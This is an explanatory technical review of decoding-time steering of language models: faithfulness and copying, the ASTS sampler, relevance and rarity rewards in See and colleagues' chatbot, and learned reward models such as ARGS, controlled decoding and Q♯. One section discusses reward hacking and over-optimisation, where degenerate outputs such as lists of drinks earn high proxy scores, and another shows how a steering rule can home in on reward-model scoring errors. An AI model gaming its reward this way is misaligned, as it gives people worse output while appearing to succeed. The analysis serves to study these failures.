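The easiest way to stay faithful to a text is to copy it. The first sentence of the FECS summary about Beckford is the first eleven words of the article. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced the faithfulness score, states that systems that extract whole sentences are largely faithful, while models that write new sentences struggle to be faithful without copying.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021). They sorted training examples by how much of each summary's wording came from its source, split them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each quarter. On a headline dataset, the model trained on the quarter with the least copying took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators rated its faithfulness at 72% on average. The model trained on the quarter with the most copying took 87% of its words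 from the source and had an average rating of 89%. The researchers also tested two published methods for improving faithfulness and found that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

Three automatic faithfulness scores also rose with copying. FEQA was not one of them, but its questions should be easy to answer correctly when a summary sentence is also in the article. Ladhak and colleagues rejected the CNN and Daily Mail articles for such studies because the accompanying human summaries already copy so much. Chen and colleagues used these articles and didn't report how much their system's summaries copied, so some of the 11-point gain may come from copying, which the reward directly encourages. Copied sentences can work well in a news summary, but a program doesn't need a language model to copy them.

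### Typical tokens

Sen, Sengupta and Dasgupta (2025) combine more terms in *Advancing Decoding Strategies*. Their method, ASTS, extends locally typical sampling, which restricts the choice of tokens before ASTS applies any reward.

The restriction relies on surprisal, which is −ln p for a token with probability p, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The entropy of the distribution is the average surprisal, weighted by each token's probability. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) explains the idea with a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but most people would expect about 60 heads and find 100 very odd. Similarly, the most probable text isn't typical. When the researchers scored human writing with language models, each word's surprisal tended to be close to the entropy at that point.

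Their sampler ranks tokens by the distance between their surprisal and the entropy. It adds tokens, closest first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold τ, then samples from that set. In the harbour example, the entropy is 0.71 and the surprisals of "harbour", "pier" and "piano" are 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35, so the distances are 0.36, 0.64 and 2.64. At τ = 0.95, the sampler keeps "harbour" and "pier" and drops "piano".

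ASTS replaces the threshold with a band from H − k₁σ to H + k₂σ, where H is the current entropy, σ is the standard deviation of the entropy over the earlier steps, and k₁ and k₂ set the band's width. Sen and colleagues describe the original bounds as fixed, but those bounds already move with the entropy at every step.

Unlike the threshold, a band can also be empty. In the paper's worked example, k₁ and k₂ are 0.3 and σ is 0.6. In the harbour example, these settings would keep only tokens with a surprisal between 0.53 and 0.89, and none of the three tokens qualifies. The published steps of the algorithm don't cover an empty band.

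### The composite score and the reward

Each token in the typical set then gets a composite score

S(v) = λ₁ × coherence + λ₂ × alignment + λ₃ × diversity.

- **Coherence** is 1 minus the distance between surprisal and entropy.
- **Alignment** is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and an embedding of the text so far.
- **Diversity** is 1/(n + ε), where n is the number of times the token has appeared and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

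The token also gets a reward. With the weights from the worked example,

R(v) = 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × relevance − 0.2 × repetition.

Repetition is n divided by the length of the text so far. Relevance has no formula of its own. Sen and colleagues suggest overlap with important keywords for summaries, and fit with the conversation for dialogue. The new probability is proportional to

P(v) × exp(R(v) − P(v)).

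This is equation 13 in their chapter. It is the tilting rule with a weight of 1, except for the −P(v) term, which slightly lowers the scores of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The decoder then renormalises the results within the typical set, optionally adjusts them with a temperature, and draws a token.

### The worked example, recomputed

The example continues the prompt "The AI system is designed to" with a vocabulary of seven words. Four of them, "analyze", "optimize", "function" and "tasks", fall inside the band. The published scores for "analyze" are 0.90 for alignment, 0.80 for relevance and 0.10 for repetition. With the stated weights, R = 0.45 + 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.67, but the published value is 0.83.

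The example also multiplies each probability by exp(S + R) instead of the exp(R − P) in equation 13. The table compares the printed results with results recomputed from the published inputs and stated weights using equation 13. The shares are percentages of the typical set.

| Token | Share before rewards | R, printed | R, recomputed | Final share, printed | Final share, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
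| analyze | 25.7% | 0.83 | 0.670 | 28% | 26.9% |
| optimize | 25.2% | 0.81 | 0.665 | 26% | 26.4% |
| function | 24.9% | 0.74 | 0.575 | 24% | 23.9% |
| tasks | 24.2% | 0.70 | 0.555 | 22% | 22.8% |

By the method's own equation, the rewards move "analyze" by only 1.2 percentage points. The printed version moves it by a little over two. (The printed intermediate values are about half of what exp(S + R) gives, but normalising them almost removes this error.)

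In this example, ASTS steers almost entirely by excluding tokens. Restricting the choice to the typical set discards 32% of the model's probability, which is a KL divergence of 0.38. The rewards add only about 0.001, so the relevance reward has very little influence on the tokens that remain.

### A tiny penalty and a bonus that can explode

A token that makes up 10% of the text so far has a repetition value of 0.1, so with a weight of 0.2 the penalty is 0.02, which lowers the token's odds by 2%. If the token appeared ten times in 100 tokens, the frequency penalty of 0.3 from the previous section would subtract 3 points, 150 times as much. Even if the entire text were one repeated token, the ASTS penalty would be only 0.2, which would lower that token's odds by 18%, too little to break any loop.

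The other terms can easily outweigh the penalty. A difference of 0.04 in alignment is enough to make up for a loss of 0.02. Words that have already appeared are likely to align well with the text so far, because they helped determine its embedding. The alignment reward may therefore favour the tokens that the penalty should discourage.

In the worked example, none of the four candidates occurs in the prompt, so by the method's own definition their repetition values should all be zero. The printed values range from 0.05 to 0.20. Setting them to zero removes the penalty and changes the final share of "analyze" from 26.9% to 26.8%.

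The diversity bonus has the opposite problem. If ε is 0.01, an unused token gets a bonus of 1/0.01 = 100. The bonus drops to 0.99 after one appearance and 0.10 after ten. If λ₃ is 0.1, an unused token in the exp(S + R) version has an advantage of about 9.9 points over one that has appeared once, which multiplies its odds by about 20,000. The decoder would avoid almost every word it had already used, including "the". If ε is 1, the same advantage shrinks to 0.05 points, so the strength of the repetition penalty would depend heavily on a constant meant only to prevent division by zero.

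Equation 13 leaves out S, so the bonus has no effect on the probabilities there. With a small ε, one version of the method nearly bans repeated words, while the other barely discourages them. FECS avoids this difficulty because both of its similarity terms are cosines with the same limits, so equal weights give them roughly equal influence.

### Scoring well on what the method rewards

Sen and colleagues tested ASTS with the same models, data and measures as *Locally Typical Sampling*. For stories, both studies used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on writing prompts. The repetition score is an average over stretches of 16, 32 and 128 tokens, and diversity is the average share of distinct token runs. *Locally Typical Sampling* also includes ratings from 1 to 5 by five paid annotators for each of 200 texts per method.

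| Stories by | Repetition | Diversity | MAUVE | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.28 | 0.85 | – | 4.12 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 4.13 |
| Locally typical sampling, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 4.15 |
| Locally typical sampling, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4.13 |
| ASTS | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.97 | not collected |

In news summaries, ASTS repeated itself less than the human writers, with a repetition score of 0.12 against their 0.13, and its MAUVE score of 0.99 was the highest in the comparison. Sen and colleagues conclude that it outperforms existing methods, including nucleus and top-k sampling. Their story comparison doesn't include nucleus sampling, top-k sampling or plain temperature sampling, which had already reached a repetition score of 0.25.

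They also judge the measures by different standards. They prefer the perplexity and word frequencies closest to those of human text, but the lowest repetition and the highest diversity. If they judged repetition and diversity by closeness to human text as well, locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 would beat ASTS on both in the story test. Its repetition score, for example, is 0.02 from the human score, compared with 0.03 for ASTS.

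ASTS is also designed to reward low repetition and high diversity, so good scores on these mostly confirm that the method does what it was built to do. Sen and colleagues report no measure of relevance to the prompt or faithfulness to the article, although relevance is a main reason for the added terms. All their measures are automatic, and the older human ratings suggest that such measures are a poor guide to quality in this setting. Locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 had the worst MAUVE score of all the methods but the highest human rating. Ratings for all the methods fell between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02, so readers barely distinguished between them, and a difference of 0.05 in repetition may not matter to readers.

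### False sentences made of source words

Both methods measure relevance by similarity in meaning. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the assumption behind such measures, which is that faithful output should lie close to its source in embedding space. But closeness doesn't depend much on who did what to whom. FECS compares each candidate with the source tokens one at a time and keeps the best match, so a false sentence can earn nearly the full reward if all its words occur somewhere in the source.

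*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives an example from a CNN article about Mount Everest. The article reports that more than 200 climbers have died trying to reach the top, and that an Indian team plans to clear rubbish from the mountain. Using only words from the article, one system joined fragments so that 200 climbers falsely appeared to have died "to clean up the trash".

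Such outright errors were fairly rare. Annotators checked 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled entirely from sentences or fragments of news articles, and found at least one problem in 30%. Most of these flawed summaries were confusing because they left something out, such as the person "he" referred to. A pronoun referred to the wrong thing in 3.9% of the summaries, and 1.1% falsely connected statements, as in the Everest example.

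Of the 16 systems, the two that produced the most problems had access to a summary written by a person and chose the sentences or fragments that shared the most wording with it. The system that took the first three sentences of the article produced the fewest problems. Overlap with a good summary is a proxy for summary quality, and maximising it favoured fragments that matched the wording but broke the connections between statements.

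Similarity can also miss a change to a single word. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) notes that words with opposite meanings are known to have high cosine similarity because people use them in similar contexts. If an article reports that profits rose, a relevance reward may give "fell" almost as much credit as "rose".

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested how well similarity separates faithful answers from false ones when a system answers from given documents. The test combined embedding similarity with two related scores and set the threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers. The combined score wrongly flagged no faithful answers when the false ones were answers to other questions. When the false answers were real errors by language models, it wrongly flagged 100% of the faithful answers in one collection, 88% in another and 50% in a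 third.

One of the three scores is close to the FECS reward. It counts the words in an answer that have no similar word in the documents. Used alone on the first collection of real errors, it wrongly flagged 98% of faithful answers. On the same collection, a small language model used as a judge wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers and caught 67% of false ones. To catch the same share of false answers, the embedding method would have wrongly flagged about 78% of faithful ones.

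These figures come from a single researcher's preprint. Detecting errors is also harder than steering, since a reward can help even if it favours true statements only slightly. But the preference in the first collection was very slight, with an average error score of 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for faithful ones. When the false answers came from other questions, the averages were 0.493 and 0.110.

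The type of error probably explains why FECS could still improve faithfulness. Sinha examined 30 examples from each of two collections. In the one built from GPT-3 texts, 73% of the errors were invented facts absent from the source, such as prizes a person had never won. In the one built from ChatGPT texts, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences that sounded plausible but were wrong. A reward for source words can suppress an invented prize, but it does little against a misattributed quotation. Chen and colleagues used models from 2021 and 2022 that had no training on human preferences, and such models tend to invent facts. A similarity reward may have much less to correct in newer models. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, if the source is wrong, the reward makes the output more likely to repeat the error.

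## What does the text look like when the weights are set too high?

A relevance reward with a low weight can bring a wandering reply back to its subject, but with a high weight it can turn the reply into a list of related words. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, gave an early and clear demonstration. They increased the weights of several hand-written reward terms, printed the replies, and had people chat with the resulting chatbots.

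Their base model was a two-layer recurrent network, small even for its time and older in design than GPT-2. They trained it first on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on conversations between people who were getting to know each other.

### A reward for staying on the subject

See and colleagues used weighted decoding, a method from a 2017 poetry generator. Beam search, here with 20 unfinished replies, extends each reply by one word v and computes

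new score = score so far + ln p(v) + Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(v).

Each feature fᵢ is a number that describes the word, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. This is the tilting rule with several rewards, applied to a running total for the whole reply.

The feature for relatedness is the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and an embedding of the other person's last message. In one example, a user asks whether the chatbot often goes to get coffee:

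| Weight | Reply | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | I am a musician. | −0.05 |
| 0 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. | −0.02 |
| 5 | I do, usually at starbucks. | 0.40 |
| 8 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. | 0.59 |
| 11 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. | 0.72 |

The reply at weight 5 is probably the best, since it answers the question and stays on the topic of coffee. At weight 8 the reply stops making sense, and at weight 11 it turns into a list of drinks. Similarity keeps rising with the weight, so a program that compared only the similarity scores would choose the list.

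### The break-even weight

Suppose a topical noun is 4 units less likely in log-probability than the ordinary next word, which makes the ordinary word about 55 times as probable. Suppose also that the noun is 0.6 more similar to the question. At weight w, the noun gains 0.6 × w points and loses 4, so it wins once

w > 4 / 0.6 ≈ 6.7.

At weight 5 the noun is still 1 point behind. At weight 8 it leads by 0.8 points, and at weight 11 by 2.6.

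Both numbers in the fraction vary from one position to the next. The topical noun may be only 1 unit behind where almost any noun could follow, so a weight of 1.7 is enough, but where the grammar requires a particular word, the gap may be 9 units and the break-even weight 15. The similarity advantage also depends on the other person's message. Many words for drinks have embeddings close to that of a question about coffee, but after "How are you?" the most similar words may have an advantage of only 0.2, so a noun 4 units behind needs a weight above 20. A weight of 8 would therefore distort some sentences and leave others unchanged. See and colleagues used a reward for rare words and observed that the point at which replies became nonsense differed from example to example.

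One unlikely noun also makes a related noun more likely. After "espresso, latte," the model gives another drink a higher probability, so the gap in log-probability shrinks and a weaker reward is enough to continue the list. This probably explains why high weights produce lists, since the grammar of a list lets related nouns follow each other without becoming very improbable.

The running total also encourages longer lists. Without a reward, every extra word lowers the score, because the logarithm of a probability is negative. With the reward, a word raises the score whenever w × f(v) is greater than −ln p(v). At weight 11, a drink with a similarity of 0.6 gets a reward of 6.6, so by the published formula, adding it raises the score even if the model gives it a probability of only 0.14%.

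### Why a repetition penalty doesn't stop the list

"Espresso", "latte" and "tea" are different words, so each earns the relevance reward and none incurs a repetition penalty. The penalty may even help create the list. If similarity alone decided, the search would repeat the most similar word in a loop. With that word penalized, it moves on to the next most similar one.

See and colleagues needed unusually strict repetition controls for the relatedness reward. They prevented the chatbot from reusing any content word, either within a reply or from its own earlier messages. They also had to block two-word runs from the other person's messages, because the chatbot would otherwise earn the reward by repeating the last message. With these controls, fewer than 0.2% of the chatbot's two-word runs repeated one from its earlier messages at every relatedness weight, but the average similarity still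 rose from 0.14 at weight 0 to 0.73 at weight 13. A penalty on similar meanings, like the one in FECS, would lower the score of "latte" after "espresso", but it would also cancel part of the relevance reward.

Penalties are more useful against loops. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that strongly steering a model's hidden states makes its text repetitive, and that a set of safeguards including a repetition penalty consistently helped.

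A high weight also does less harm if the reward stops once the wanted word has appeared. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 Large a very similar bonus for words close in meaning to a chosen guide word. They increased the weight as the text grew, to infinity if necessary, until the guide word appeared. The program then dropped that word from its list of targets. A word with the same stem also counted as an appearance, to avoid phrases such as "protective protection". In a user study, forcing the guide words into the text had no effect on its fluency.

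### Rare words and question marks

See and colleagues also rewarded rare words to make replies less generic. The reward ranges from 0 for the most common word in the training conversations to 1 for the rarest. When a user mentioned studying law, the unsteered chatbot replied that it sounded like fun. At weight 3, it also asked how long the user had been studying. At weight 7, it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test." At weight 10, it wrote "Oh wow!" followed by foreign-looking gibberish that included "yi hao hui bu acara sya gila". The average rarity of its words had risen from 17% to 72%. Fragments of other languages are among the rarest words in mostly English data, so they get some of the highest rewards.

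The reward for asking questions was even cruder. It gave a word a score of 1 if the word was on a short list that included "how", "what", "who" and the question mark, and 0 otherwise. High weights produced "What???????" and "Who? When? How?", because every question mark earned the full reward. A negative weight, meant to reduce questions, also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit".

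Repetition penalties can also interfere with questions. See and colleagues trained a version of the chatbot to ask a question in every message, but with a penalty on reused word pairs, it did so only 80% of the time. Many questions need the same pairs, such as "do you" and "what is". When they removed this penalty from the search and used it only to rank the finished candidates, the rate rose to 99.5%.

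### What people thought of the chatbots

Crowdworkers chatted with one of 28 versions of the chatbot for six turns and then rated it, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. More than 100 people rated each version, and See and colleagues adjusted the scores for strict and lenient raters. The results for the relatedness reward were as follows, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 on each rating:

| Weight | Similarity | Engaging | Listening | Making sense | Fluency | Avoiding repetition (out of 3) |
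|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.55 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 3.35 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.93 | 2.74 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.63 |

No setting did better than leaving the reward out. The reward should have made the chatbot seem a better listener by fixing the unrelated replies of plain beam search, but at weight 13 its listening score was about the same as beam search's (2.47). Raters also found the chatbot somewhat more repetitive at high weights, although it could not reuse its content words, perhaps because a list of synonyms can still feel repetitive.

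Human replies in the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.17. The chatbot was already close to that without the reward, so higher weights pushed it towards a level of similarity that people don't show in conversation.

Before the study, See and colleagues read 100 examples and judged the chatbot less likely to ignore the user at weight 5. The crowdworkers rated it slightly lower at that weight, both for listening and for making sense. The researchers suggest that the crowdworkers were less tolerant of slightly nonsensical replies and more tolerant of generic ones. The difference in listening is within the uncertainty, and the study tested no weights between 0 and 5, so a weight of 1 or 2 might still help slightly.

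Penalising repetition worked much better. Under plain beam search, 47% of the chatbot's word pairs had already occurred in its earlier messages, compared with 5% in human conversations. As the penalty increased, engagement rose from 2.29 to 2.93, close to the 3.04 that human partners received. The best setting allowed less than 1% repetition, and a complete ban on repeated pairs scored almost the same, at 2.87. Strong penalties probably did little harm because a higher weight has no further effect once a reply contains no repeats, whereas almost any reply could be made more similar to a question. The conversations also lasted only six short turns, which left little time for the damage that penalties cause in long texts.

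With the reward for rare words, engagement peaked at weight 4, rising from 2.82 without the reward to 2.96, then fell to 2.39 at weight 8. At weight 4, the chatbot's words were almost exactly as rare as those in human conversations. But the best weight depends on what people judge. When other crowdworkers read pairs of conversations and chose the more interesting chatbot, 76% preferred weight 4 to no reward and 84% preferred weight 6 to no reward, even though weight 6 had received lower ratings for fluency and sense than weight 4.

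### Do newer models fail in the same way?

Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, ran a similar test on Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They added a constant to the logits of tokens that matched any of 25 words associated with a topic, rather than computing similarities. Moderate constants increased the share of topic words, while two standard measures of summary quality stayed stable. Above a constant of 10, which multiplies a token's odds by about 22,000, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words. A better base model therefore doesn't prevent this failure if the reward is large enough. The researchers used only automatic measures of quality, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed damage at lower constants.

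Even a much smaller bonus can be too large. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards one of three reading levels. At each step, their program adds a fixed bonus to the half of the model's 100 most probable tokens that is most typical of the desired level. GPT-4o, the judge, recognised the intended level in 65% of texts at a bonus of 1 and in 85% at 1.5, but its accuracy fell at 2 and 2.5. An and colleagues explain that large bonuses favour words that are typical of the level but fit the context poorly, which makes the text less coherent and its level harder to recognise. The decline was gradual, probably because the program never promotes a token from outside the top 100. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of the texts they checked, but they didn't compare different bonuses.

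In a third test, the text also collapsed at high weights, but the cause was probably a faulty reward rather than an excessive weight. In *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, Ahmed (2026) steered TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, towards the style of *Don Quixote* and two other collections of text. He counted which tokens follow which in each collection and added the weighted logarithms of these probabilities to the logits. At high weights, the text became incoherent and resembled the target style less than before. The published formula changes only the logits of tokens found in the collection's tables. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the formula lowers the logits of words typical of *Don Quixote* and leaves those of words missing from the tables unchanged. If a token has a probability of 1% in all three of the tables that the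 method combines, the highest weight cuts its odds relative to a missing token by a factor of 100. This fits Ahmed's finding that the share of generated word pairs also found in the novel fell from 48% to 14%.

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's hidden states instead of a reward to its logits, but it also fails at high strengths. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested it on summaries by 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Above a strength of about 2, the models first invented facts that fitted the desired property, such as a positive tone, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. The invented facts are harder to notice because the text still reads well. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched small Qwen and Llama models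 from English to Chinese and found that extreme settings often led to loops, so text with a high proportion of Chinese wasn't necessarily coherent.

### Is this reward hacking?

The list of drinks fits the definition of reward hacking, because an error in the measure raises its similarity score even though it makes the reply worse. But beam search applies the same formula to every word and learns nothing from one conversation to the next, so weighted decoding involves no agent that discovers a loophole and decides to use it, despite what the word "hacking" suggests.

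Other descriptions avoid this suggestion. See and colleagues wrote of "unintended side-effects" and of outputs going "off-distribution". *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced a way of steering GPT-2 through its hidden states, warned that unchecked steering soon produces "adversarial or fooling examples". The comparison is apt because attackers can run almost the same search to cause the error that a chatbot's designer wants to avoid. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), for example, uses beam search to mislead a similarity model with text that is both probable under a language model and similar to a given target.

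"Reward hacking" is therefore a reasonable name for how the text earns its score, but it is misleading if it leads people to look for a motive in the model, because the fault lies in a formula and a weight that a person chose. The name also doesn't fit every bad output. In the activation steering tests, topic scores fell at a strength of 5 because the text had broken down, so the bad output didn't even earn a higher topic score. For the chatbot ratings, "over-optimisation" is more precise because it doesn't imply that anyone exploited the measure.

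## How do learned reward models steer the choice of each token?

A similarity formula scored a list of coffee drinks above a sensible answer because it measured only closeness in meaning. A reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's judgements of text, replaces such formulas. If people dislike lists of drinks, the network can learn to give those lists low scores. The program still multiplies the score by a weight and adds the result to the token's logit.

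The judgements come in two forms. People may rate single texts, for example for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the rating. Or they pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. For such pairs, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 at

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of 1 point means that people choose response 1 in 73% of cases, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. But people judge finished texts, while a decoder needs a score after every token. Token-level methods differ mainly in where they get that score.

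### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, steered GPT-2 Large with a much smaller scorer, a version of GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters. At each step, their program does the following:

1. It takes the most probable tokens under the base model, for example the top 20.
2. It appends each of them to the text so far, and the scorer rates the 20 resulting beginnings between 0 and 1.
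3. It multiplies each rating by the weight, adds the result to the token's logit, applies the softmax and samples a token.

The scorer for reducing toxicity was trained on 2 million comments that people had rated. After every token, it had to predict the rating of the whole comment, and later errors counted for more. Early in a comment, its best prediction is the average rating of comments that start the same way, so it learns to score unfinished text.

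They tested it on prompts that can lead to toxic text, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. A separate classifier, Google's Perspective API, measured toxicity. The table gives the average score of each prompt's most toxic continuation and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Weight | Highest toxicity | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
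| Base model | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.54 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.06 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.70 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.97 |

The ratings of rival tokens often differ very little, so even a large weight may change a logit by only a few points. At weight 300, a difference of 0.01 adds 3 points to a logit, which multiplies the odds by about 20. Most of the reduction in toxicity occurs by weight 100. Raising the weight from 100 to 300 removes toxic text from only a few more prompts and increases perplexity by almost half. A weight of 50 already matched PPO and Quark, two methods that retrain the model, which reached toxicity scores of 0.218 and 0.196 at similar perplexities. However, nobody rated the texts by hand, and 20 tokens are too few to show whether steering damages longer texts.

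### ARGS and the prefix problem

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used an ordinary reward model trained on pairs of finished responses. At each step, their program appends each of the 10 most probable tokens to the text, applies the reward model to the fragment as if it were a complete response, and picks the token with the highest

score(v) = base model's score for v + w × r(text so far + v).

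ARGS used a reward model trained on dialogues in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. On pairs held out from training, the model scored the crowdworkers' choice higher 75% of the time. With the reward given a weight of 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding with the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. This figure means little, because the same reward model steered the text and graded it. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the ARGS response as better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons.

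As the weight increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Too high a weight therefore reduced the proxy reward that the search was meant to maximise, whereas in over-optimisation the proxy keeps rising. Khanov and colleagues suspect that high weights favour short-term rewards over the quality of the whole response.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, identified a more basic fault. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on finished responses constrains only the scores of finished responses, so the reward model may give a fragment any score. In their extreme example, every fragment scores 0 and only the complete text gets its proper score, which fits the training data perfectly but provides no guidance until the last token. Real networks probably generalise better than that, but nothing in their training ensures it. Xu,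 Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer.

Rashid and colleagues address this by also training the reward model on partial responses. If people preferred one response to another, then for every i, the first i tokens of the preferred response are treated as better than the first i tokens of the other. Nobody could sensibly compare two such fragments, but with enough data the scores reflect how often responses that start this way are preferred. In their tests, this method outperformed ARGS and did nearly as well as retraining the language model. They also list reward-augmented decoding among the methods that suffer from the prefix problem, although its scorer learned from every prefix.

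A year later, largely the same team found a weakness in this remedy. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a beginning that can lead to the best response or to two poor ones. If the dataset contains one comparison for each of these responses, the beginning appears in one preferred response and two rejected ones, so the scorer learns to avoid it. The score therefore depends on which continuations happen to be in the data.

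### From whole texts to one token

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the score of an unfinished text, or prefix, as the average final reward if the base model completes it. This score is called the value function, and the new probability of a token v is proportional to p(v) × exp(w × value). One way to learn the value is to let the base model write complete responses and train the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix. Another uses the fact that a prefix's value must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities.

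This rule is optimal if each step is a separate trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues note that this goal is more restrictive than a trade-off over whole responses, which retraining methods use. The correct rule for whole responses starts from exponential tilting of complete texts:

q(text) ∝ p(text) × exp(w × r(text)).

The probability of token v at the next step is the sum of q over all texts that start with the current text followed by v. In each of these texts, the base model's probability contains the factor p(v), multiplied by the probability of the remaining tokens. Taking p(v) out of the sum gives

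q(v) ∝ p(v) × E[exp(w × final reward) | v],

where E is the average over all the ways in which the base model might continue after v. Controlled decoding averages the reward first and then applies the exponential. The correct rule applies the exponential first and then averages.

Suppose the weight is 2 and the base model gives tokens A and B equal probability. Token A always leads to a reward of 0.5. Token B leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its average is also 0.5, and controlled decoding treats the two alike. The correct rule gives A a factor of exp(1) = 2.72 and B a factor of (exp(0) + exp(2)) / 2 = 4.19, so B becomes 1.54 times as likely as A.

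B is worth more because the steering continues after this token. After B, the same rule leads to the good continuation 88% of the time, whereas the plain average is calculated as if the base model finished the text unaided. The final reward averages 0.73 under the correct rule and 0.69 under controlled decoding. The correct rule also moves slightly further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.22 instead of 0.16. But tilting at weight 2 maximises the reward minus half the divergence, and on that measure the correct rule still scores higher, at 0.620 against 0.608.

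Taking the logarithm of the factor and dividing by the weight turns it back into a reward, called the "soft value". For B, the soft value is 0.51 at weight 0.1, 0.72 at weight 2 and 0.97 at weight 20. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it moves between the average and the maximum reward. A strongly steered decoder reliably reaches the best continuation, so the reward of that continuation determines the token's value.

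The mathematics is older than these methods, but it is hard to apply because nobody can enumerate all continuations. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) derives the same sum for short segments, then approximates it with the reward model's score for the fragment. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) gives a more general formula that also raises the base model's probabilities to a power, as a change of temperature would.

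The rule is correct only for the proxy reward, so it finds rare scoring errors as effectively as it finds rare good continuations. Suppose a third token, C, leads to worthless text, which the reward model correctly scores at 0 in 99% of cases but mistakenly scores at 3 in the other 1%. The average score is 0.03, so controlled decoding would mostly avoid C. Under the correct rule, however, C gets a factor of 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(6) = 5.02, which is more than B gets. After C is chosen, the later steps steer the text to the mistakenly scored continuations 80% of the time.

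### Does the correct rule work better?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) implement the correct rule in *Q♯*. They illustrate its advantage with a choice between a branch that always yields a reward of 0.1 and a branch that yields 0 except in 5% of cases, when it yields 1. As the weight grows, controlled decoding comes to choose the first branch, while the correct rule reaches the outcome worth 1.

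To train the scorer, they let the steered model begin an answer, switch to the base model at a random point, and record whether the final answer is correct. The scorer therefore learns from the kinds of beginnings that steering produces. They used a scorer with 1 billion parameters and a weight of 10 on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and contest mathematics (MATH):

| Base model and test | Accuracy, unsteered | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
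|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ answered slightly more questions correctly than controlled decoding and stayed much closer to the base model. At high weights, controlled decoding did worse than the unsteered model, while Q♯ was more stable. The two methods differ in their training, so these results can't be attributed to the rule alone. On validation questions from GSM8K, a second round of training data alone raised Q♯ from 82.3% to 83.5%, which is more than its lead over controlled decoding on the test. The reward here was whether the answer was correct. With a reward model for human preferences, rare errors like the one after token C could matter more.

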